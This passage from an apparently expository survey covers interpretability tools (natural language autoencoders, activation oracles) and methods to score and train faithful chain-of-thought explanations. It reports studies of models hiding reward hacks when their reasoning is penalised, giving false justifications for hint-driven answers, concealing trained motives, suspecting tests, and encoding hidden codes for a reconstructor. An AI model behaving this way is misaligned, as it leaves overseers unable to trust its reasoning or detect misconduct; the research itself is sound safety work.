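A question can give the oracle a cue. If an auditor asks whether a model represents its user as Russian, the oracle can produce a plausible "yes" without reading anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both the questions and the need for known answers. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation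 and writes a description of it, up to about 500 tokens long. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Cut texts off at random points and save the model's activation at the last token of each.
2. Have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each text up to the cut.
3. Train the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.
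4. Set the summaries aside. For each activation in a new batch, have the verbaliser write several descriptions.
5. Reward each description according to how closely the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it, and adjust the verbaliser so that the better descriptions become more likely.
6. Train the reconstructor for one step on the same descriptions and activations, then return to step 4.

Steps 4 to 6 use reinforcement learning because a description consists of separate words, so the training software can't trace the reconstructor's error back through it to the verbaliser. Both networks work to reduce the same loss:

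L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, scaled to length 1, z is the description that the verbaliser writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The team reports the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average activation, h̄. For example, if an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. If the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 0.4, a reconstructor that always makes errors of this size has an FVE of 1 − 0.08/0.4 = 0.8.

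The FVE is typically between 0.3 and 0.4 after step 3, and reinforcement learning raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So about half of the final score comes from imitating summaries written by a model that read the text but never saw the activations.

### What the first summaries leave behind

The instructions for those summaries asked Claude to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting the next words, and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions are leading and introduce unknown biases into the descriptions. The summaries are short paragraphs with bold headings, and the final descriptions keep this format, although the headings do nothing to lower the loss.

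The descriptions are readable because the verbaliser first learned to imitate readable summaries. The style persists partly because reinforcement learning starts from it and a penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far. Without the summaries, the verbaliser's first outputs were nonsense, and in some early experiments the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The designers wanted the verbaliser to imitate this style, but it makes a description look like an account of a model's thoughts whether or not it is one.

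In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), a team from MATS, a research training programme, changed the summaries to see which parts would remain after reinforcement learning. They first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary. It disappeared from the descriptions within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Praise of Carthage woven through the summaries took slightly longer to disappear. The team attributes this to the length limit on descriptions, which leads training to remove words that don't help the reconstructor.

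Next, they asked Claude for summaries in which every statement was false, and trained a second autoencoder on those. The table compares the two autoencoders. A claim counts as plausible if it is true of the text.

| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after imitating the summaries | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after imitating the summaries | 21% | 0.08% |
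| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder ended with almost the same reconstruction score, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false summaries had nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and those words may be most of what the reconstructor needs. An autoencoder trained only on the final paragraph of each summary, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67.

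This experiment supports the argument of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Results from a parallel method by Chalnev also support this argument. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

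The MATS team used a small model and little data. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, although its fraction of variance explained (FVE) is lower, at 0.61. The team reports, based on Anthropic's figures, that 64% of this autoencoder's claims about a text's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about names and 24% about details.

### Hidden codes and edited rhymes

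A verbaliser could earn its reward by hiding a code in its phrasing, as with one type of proposal in the vault contest. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewriting the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting them to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but shortening also removes information.

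These rewrites would miss a code made of false statements, because translating a false statement leaves it false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found such codes in small models trained on stories and market scenes built from templates, where the true content of each activation was known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. Dingeto exposed this by substituting a separately trained reconstructor, which reduced the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Nobody has shown such codes in a large model, but testing with a separate reconstructor seems a better way to look for them than translation.

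The other checks by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues were mostly favourable. In five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on classification for Opus 4.6. They note that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five tests, so the tests only compare one autoencoder with another. The descriptions also agreed well with the features that sparse autoencoders found in the same activations, though the descriptions were often more specific.

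They also tested the descriptions by intervention. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had to complete the couplet, which it did with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before any of the second line existed, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break:

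h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = R(edited) − R(original)

When α was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a prompt that asked for an odd number but contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the activations at the end of the formula made odd answers much more common, and pushing the activations in a random direction worked less well. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public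 service.

Both experiments show that the reconstructor turns words into directions that affect what the model does. The experiments are weaker evidence that the verbaliser's description was accurate, because a person could have written the text about the rabbit or the reward after reading the prompt.

### Invented details

The descriptions also made false claims about the text, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulation. The description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket" that was not in the prompt, and a description of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. The researchers had expected training to reduce it, because deleting a true claim from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false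 one. They advise readers to trust themes over details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, which were more often true.

Confabulation seems to get worse during training on smaller open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three of them. An index that combines unsupported claims with writing faults rose with the FVE, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. For the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were false or had no support in the text. Including unsupported claims in this count may explain part of the difference from Anthropic's flat rate. The MATS team also saw plausibility fall during training, so the flat rate may be specific to Claude models.

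The same descriptions carried a lot of information. Given only a description, a separate language model picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96.6% of the time. One example shows how both results can be true. A text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the text ended by giving someone's real name, but it gave three wrong versions of the name, including "Kristopher Ellis".

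Dingeto found that the reconstruction score depends little on the details in the text. Using a released autoencoder for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction, though the test isn't very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Hiding the content words ruined the reconstruction, while paraphrasing did not, so the score depends mostly on the gist. Many of the details may not be in the activation, since probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic.

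Lek and colleagues identify another reason in the loss itself. Many activations can fit the same description z. If μ(z) is their average, the lowest error the reconstructor can expect is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that rules out up and down is informative, but left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. The expected error remains 2, so the verbaliser gets no reward for the information. An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to remove the noise. Ruling out up and down now helps, because the noisy copy often leaves it unclear whether the original pointed up or right. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of confabulation.

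A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) did this for the last 50 steps of training, using a language model to check each claim against the text, and accuracy rose substantially. Applying the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. Lek and colleagues warn that this check favours descriptions of the text over information that only the activations contain.

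### A fault traced to its training data

The advice to trust recurring themes has led to at least one discovery that didn't depend on believing the descriptions. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the reply was still in Russian after Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five such conversations they examined, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the reply and hardly ever mentioned any other foreign language.

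The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's first language was not English. The team suspected that some of its training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. Finding the cause by questioning an oracle would have been hard, because nobody had a reason to ask whether the user was Russian.

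The tool uses about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so the team considers it impractical to cover every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Reading the model or reading the text

An oracle that scores well may be reconstructing the original text from the activations and then answering as any reader would. It would then resemble the human simulator in the vault story. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a baseline that gave the same language model only the original text and the question. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. The paper compared this baseline with two translation methods. LIT trains on questions about assistants' instructions, like the first part of the oracles' training. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a copy of the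 model without any training. The table shows average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Neither method beat the text-only baseline on average. The team also trained a network to rebuild the text from the activations, then had an ordinary model answer from the rebuilt text. This matched LIT on most questions, so the activations contain enough of the text to explain LIT's success on them.

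In a second set of experiments, the answers were in the target model's weights, not in the prompts. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on biographies of invented people, then gave it new prompts about them and passed its activations to LIT, a translator that hadn't been trained on the biographies. When the biographies followed common associations between names and countries, LIT got the country right 72% of the time. When the facts were shuffled among the people, it got 3%, and its answers fitted the unshuffled facts better, so it was apparently guessing from the names. When both the people and the facts were fantasy, it scored zero on everything.

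The researchers then reversed the arrangement, so that the translator had been trained on the fantasy biographies and the target model had not. LIT now gave the correct facts for between 12% and 45% of questions, depending on the type of fact. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but a faithful translator would not have reported facts that the target model had never learned. The translator presumably identified a name from the activations and answered from its own training.

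Karvonen and colleagues had an early version of this critique and rebuilt the test with shuffled facts, using oracles that had not been trained on the biographies either. On open models, accuracy was about 5% for untrained translators and about 14% for trained oracles. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. These scores are low, but they show that an oracle can sometimes output information that is in neither the text nor its own weights.

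### Oracles that miss what they trained on

A translator can also fail to report information that is plainly present in the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle read a model worse after training on that model's own activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word game, each with one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained oracles on the activations of different copies and asked each oracle for the secret word. The table gives results for copies that had trained only on the game and gave hints about their word.

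| The oracle trained on activations from | Exact word | Exact word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, with no secret word | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still identify the word from the oracle's own activations far more often than chance. Undoing the fine-tuning in a few of the oracle's middle layers made the right word more likely again. On a model that was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the oracle trained on "moon" did the opposite.

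A likely cause is that the secret word affected every activation in the oracle's training but was never the answer to a question, so the oracle learned to disregard it. Bersia and Gaintseva show where the failure occurs but not why training produces it. They tested one model and five planted words, and the gap was smaller for copies that refused to give hints. Still, an auditor who trains an oracle on a model suspected of hiding something could end up with an oracle that misses it. Using an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model looks safer.

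### Evidence that would settle the question

A description is informative about the model if it contains information that could not have come from the input text or the translator's own weights. Li and colleagues suggest testing this by choosing inputs on which the target model and the translator would give different answers, then checking whether the translator changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

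By this standard, the secret-word results are better evidence than a more striking result from Anthropic. Its researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known errors in the systems that grade models, and to conceal this. An automated auditor found this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, compared with less than 3% without one. But the autoencoder's verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had already learned from the same documents about grading errors. The oracles for the secret-keeping models started from the original model and could not have learned the secrets that way.

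The descriptions of Claude suspecting a test, as in the blackmail scenario, raise the same difficulty. They indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate. A verbaliser that only recognised test-like text would show the same pattern. In a more telling experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left the prompts unchanged and added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations. The measured suspicion rose on all six tests they tried, and fell when they subtracted the direction. The verbaliser was therefore responding to a change in the activations that did not come from the prompt.

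Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer, giving it either the text or a handful of descriptions of its own activations. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of 32 phrasings of the question, so the descriptions pass the test that LIT and Patchscopes failed. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so the clues were in the text, and the verbaliser may have drawn some of the conclusions itself. Accuracy on the period of a book also fell later in training while reconstruction was still improving.

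A harder test is whether a description helps predict what the model would do if its prompt changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from real conversations and found their causes by editing the prompts. In one conversation, a Gemma model misstated the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. A second language model then read each conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. The second model could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

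None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions for either model studied, and this held for three families of predictor. The outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Bazzani and Mossing likewise found that none of their improvements helped descriptions show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that a model's activations may contain little information about what it would have done in other circumstances, in which case a better translator would not help.

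## Scoring a model's account of its own decisions

Activation translators did not help a second model predict how an edit to a prompt would change behaviour. Language models also write about their own decisions, in a chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers) or in an explanation afterwards, and developers can test that text in the same way. They can also train a model to write this text, using as the training signal either a judge's opinion of the text or whether it helps an observer predict what the model will do.

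### Reasoning that looks right

In 2023, OpenAI published about 800,000 human labels rating individual steps in model-written solutions to math problems as positive, negative or neutral. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these labels and used it to choose among many solutions to each problem. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% when the second model was trained only on whether final answers were correct.

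Such a label records whether a careful reader would accept the step, which the reader can judge without knowing how the model reached its answer. This matters little in mathematics, where a valid chain of steps supports the answer however the model found it. It matters more when something other than the stated steps can determine the answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news article, in 2025 Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Anthropic then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models' reasoning often gave false justifications for those answers.

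Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which training accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks (ways of earning reward without doing the task as intended) to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce Google's safety work on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

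If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, and there were 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning and omitted 11. At the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it would mention 80 and omit 46. Someone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would conclude that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the hacking words stayed about as frequent as before. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty changed the wording, but weaker evidence that it caused the extra hacking, since models can discover more hacks as training goes on anyway. Similarly, the skin-cancer classifiers' attribution maps moved off the plasters, but their accuracy suggested that they still used the plasters.

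Google's stated policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi thinks practices like Google's have not yet put enough pressure on models to degrade monitoring much, but suspects that indirect pressure may be making monitoring harder. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, a post by Google DeepMind's alignment team (gdmalignment, 2026), explains why a model's written reasoning could become hard to monitor. If a task is too hard to do without writing, the relevant information must be somewhere in the reasoning, but people may not be able to understand it. Models tend to reason in readable language because they learned from human text, and training can erode that tendency.

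### Predicting the answer to an altered question

The second signal depends on counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an observer can read a model's explanation of one answer and then predict its answers to altered versions of the question. Unlike in leakage-adjusted simulatability, the observer has to apply the stated reason to a new case, so the explanation's wording is less likely to reveal the answer.

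In this invented example, a model answers that a man in his sixties has heart disease and gives the explanation "because exercise brings on his chest pain". An observer predicts the model's answers to four altered questions, first from the original answer alone, then from the answer and the explanation.

| Change to the patient | Predicted without the explanation | Predicted with it | Model's answer |
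|---|---|---|---|
| No pain on exercise, but high cholesterol | disease | no disease | no disease |
| In his forties | no disease | disease | no disease |
| High cholesterol | disease | disease | disease |
| Lower blood pressure | no disease | disease | disease |

The observer gets two answers right without the explanation and three with it. The explanation helped in the first and last cases. It misled the observer in the second because the model also relied on age, which the explanation omitted.

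*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

In the example this is (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 50%. The researchers applied this measure to 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, built from tables of real data on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The altered question was another entry from the same table that differed from the original in at most two features. The normalised gain, averaged over five observer models, ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The researchers drew the same conclusion when observers read the chain of thought instead of the explanation written for users.

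Larger models gave more helpful explanations in the Qwen 3 family, but among the proprietary models there was no clear trend.

The study also compared a model's explanations with ones written by other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped observers more, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers attribute this partly to self-knowledge that other models lack. Similarity may also play a part, since closely related models described a Llama model's internal features as well as the model itself did. A model's own text might reveal its habits simply because the same habits produced it, but that would not make the text less useful for prediction.

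### Training on the prediction

An earlier method taught models to disclose only one kind of influence, cues in the prompt. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to acknowledge cues such as a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded following new cues to wrong answers. Afterwards, 6% of the model's responses were reward hacks that it did not disclose in its reasoning, compared with 88% for a model that had not been fine-tuned this way. The fine-tuned model still followed cues, but it acknowledged them in its reasoning up to 94% of the time.

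Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use prediction as the training signal. When the altered questions involve cues, their method works as follows:

1. Add a cue to a question. The altered question is the same question without the cue.
2. Run the model on both versions and save its reasoning and answers.
3. Give a second model, the simulator, the question with the cue and the reasoning and answer it produced. The simulator predicts the answer to the version without the cue, and the reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.
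4. If the reasoning fails, have the model rewrite it to state the cue's influence, trying up to ten times until the simulator predicts correctly.
5. Train the model to make the passing reasoning more likely and the failing reasoning less likely, then repeat from step 2.

For a question x with passing reasoning r⁺ and failing reasoning r⁻, and their answers y⁺ and y⁻, step 5 minimises

−R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

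Here p is the probability that the model produces the text, λ is 0.4, and ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a simulator that saw only the answer. Step 5 also includes some of the model's existing answers to the altered questions, to keep those answers stable.

This loss does not penalise a model for following a cue. In one test, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the last doughnut, which her husband had been saving, and the user adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model mentioned the user's opinion in its reasoning but justified answering "no" only on the grounds that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that the act was inconsiderate and that it would normally answer "yes", but would adjust to the user's view. It still answered "no", but a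 reader could now tell what it would have answered without the user's opinion.

Most questions are unaffected by any cue, so accuracy is a poor measure here. The cues used in training changed 35% of the answers that gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, gave to general-knowledge exam questions. A simulator that never reported any influence would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore use

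score = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate))

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. A simulator that never reports influence scores 0. On four datasets, training gpt-oss-120b raised this score by at least 31 points. On SNLI, the sentence pairs for which crowd workers had written explanations, recall rose from 12% to 87% with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning.

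Asking a model for honest reasoning worked less well than training it. The best prompts left Qwen3-235B 25 points behind the trained version, although a prompt that described the test in detail did help. Telling gpt-oss-120b to reason for longer made little difference. Training on sampled reasoning without the rewriting step took more than ten hours to reach a score that the full method reached in two. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, while the full method left the length almost unchanged. The full method usually lowered accuracy on the task by 1 or 2 points.

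For the other kind of altered question, a language model writes a related question closer to what a user might ask, for example by changing "most" to "least" or asking about a different mixture. With these questions, the simulator's accuracy on SNLI rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning. The prediction signal can also reward this, because a model can pass the test by changing its behaviour to fit its explanation. That helps a user who wants consistency, but it does not make the explanation a better report of the original decision.

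Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward the explanation directly. One of their examples asks why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. With the word "secretly" added, suppose the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation should then mention the secrecy. If the added word had not changed the answer, the explanation should leave it out. The reward is

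r = 1 if the explanation mentions the added words exactly when they changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

They evaluate the result by measuring how strongly mentioning the words correlates with being influenced by them across a whole dataset. To see how the two measures differ, suppose an added word changes 20 of 100 answers.

| Model | Mentions the word in the 20 changed answers | Mentions it in the other 80 | Average reward | Correlation |
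|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions it | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Always mentions it | 20 | 80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Usually reports it correctly | 18 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

A model that never mentions the word earns most of the available reward, although its explanations don't show whether the word influenced its decisions. Cheah and colleagues point out that, on a balanced dataset, never mentioning the word and mentioning it regardless of whether it had an influence both give a correlation of zero. Never mentioning it still earns half the available reward on such a dataset, so the mix of training examples matters.

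In the team's experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models, the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and to 0.691 on questions the models had not trained on. The team also checked whether the trained models were gaming the reward by writing very short explanations or copying the prompt, and concluded that they were not.

They first tried a simpler method, fine-tuning models to answer yes or no when asked whether an added phrase had changed their answer. The correlation between these replies and the truth rose above 0.66, but the models' ordinary explanations still didn't mention the influential phrases.

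### Whether the gains carry over

A model that has learned to report its reasons in general should also report kinds of influence that were absent from its training. Hase and Potts found some transfer of this kind. Their trained models disclosed six cues that they had not seen in training, and a smaller version of gpt-oss trained on exam questions improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But training hardly helped with cues against an answer, such as a comment in the prompt marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the score rose from 34% to 72% on cues that favour an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts also saw no transfer between the cues and the related questions.

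Cheah and colleagues found similarly limited transfer. Training Llama on randomly inserted words made it somewhat better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, but training it on opinions did not make it better at disclosing the influence of random words. Qwen showed no transfer in either direction.

Doi and colleagues had asked whether gains carry over between styles of explanation. They removed each word of an input in turn and found the one whose removal most lowered the probability of the model's answer:

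influence of word w = p(answer | input) − p(answer | input without w)

They then trained models to explain their answers in one of three styles: naming that word, rewriting the input with the word blanked out, or replacing it to reverse the answer. For "I hate waking up early", the explanations would be "hate", the sentence with "hate" blanked out, and "I love waking up early". An explanation passes if editing the input accordingly changes the model's answer. The table gives the share that passed for a 13-billion-parameter model, before and after training on the same style and task.

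| Style | Sentiment of posts | Sentence pairs (SNLI) | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0% → 25.5% | 17.7% → 29.9% | 18.5% → 28.1% |
| Blank it out | 11.0% → 20.4% | 31.7% → 30.6% | 14.9% → 26.5% |
| Replace it | 30.3% → 59.5% | 24.3% → 19.2% | 4.9% → 41.7% |

Seven of the nine results improved. In most cases, training on correct answers without explanations had little effect or made the explanations worse. The shares stay low partly because many answers do not depend on any single word. In the sentiment task, when the model had to name the word, even the explanations that Doi and colleagues built for training passed only about 30% of the time.

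A model trained in one style usually improved in the others too. All three styles need the same information, the word that matters most, so this transfer is easier than it may seem. Transfer to a new task was reliable only for naming the word. A model trained on sentiment gained 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. On those tasks it named words such as "Iraq" and "Google" instead of "hate" and "sad", which is some evidence that it had not just learned a fixed list of words. These were older models, and the explanations were mostly one word long.

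The three studies used different models and tests, but all found that gains held for influences similar to those in training and shrank or disappeared for less similar ones. The models may be learning to look for particular kinds of influence and report them. Hase and Potts suggest covering many kinds of altered question in training, which would extend the gains to more kinds of influence, but they would still weaken beyond those.

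### Who chooses the altered questions

This method tests an explanation only on the alterations that somebody tries. If nobody had made the heart patient younger, the explanation that omitted age would have passed every check. Penalties on marked pixels had the same weakness.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* criticises several earlier ways of choosing test questions. Changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts. Inserting random words can produce questions that make no sense. A question too far from the original tests something other than the explanation. In one example, a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights, and an observer must predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The observer needs to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation had no reason to include.

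Taking altered questions from real tables avoids nonsense and keeps the changes small, but it limits the test to ordinary cases. A developer worried about deception cares most about unusual ones. Hase and Potts instead keep only related questions where the simulator and the model disagree about the right answer, so the simulator cannot succeed by answering the question itself. They acknowledge that their cues are artificial and that neither kind of question corresponds to a particular danger.

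### Judges that share the model's habits

The observer in these studies is usually another language model, and its tendencies affect the score. Poché and colleagues found that an observer that makes the same mistakes as the model can predict them without any explanation. This leaves less room for the explanation to improve the observer's predictions.

A judge that shares a model's habits can also be too easy to convince. Exame reports a simulated security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only a log of the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. The institute warned that models from one family may have the same blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which the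 institute said made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of logs or explain why the monitor did worse, so shared blind spots are only one possible cause. Exame also notes that in other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

Training with a simulator could also teach the model phrases that the simulator reads as a prediction but a person would read differently, much like the codes in Dingeto's activation translators. Testing with a separately trained reader should help here too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes a step in that direction by averaging over five observers from several companies, although it measured explanations and did not train models to produce them.

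### Averages and worst cases

Explanations can improve observers' predictions on average while some still mislead every observer. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the leading proprietary models.

In one of these cases, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same question.

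The researchers looked for a pattern in such failures by comparing how often explanations misled observers when a feature changed and when it did not. In the income task, the rate was about 1.4 times as high when the person's education changed and about 1.25 times as high when their occupation changed. It was no higher when sex, race or age changed. They conclude that most failures reflect the difficulty of describing how the model weighs the relevant features, and that there is little sign of models hiding social bias. This is reassuring about typical failures but is weak evidence about rare ones, because a model that misrepresented only one decision in 10,000 would score almost the same as one that explained them all honestly.

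Training that rewards average performance has the same limit. Even after Hase and Potts's most successful training, the simulator missed 13% of the influenced answers on SNLI, and the researchers had planted those influences. Somebody could instead search for altered questions on which an explanation fails, much as Camburu's team searched for contradictions in 2019.
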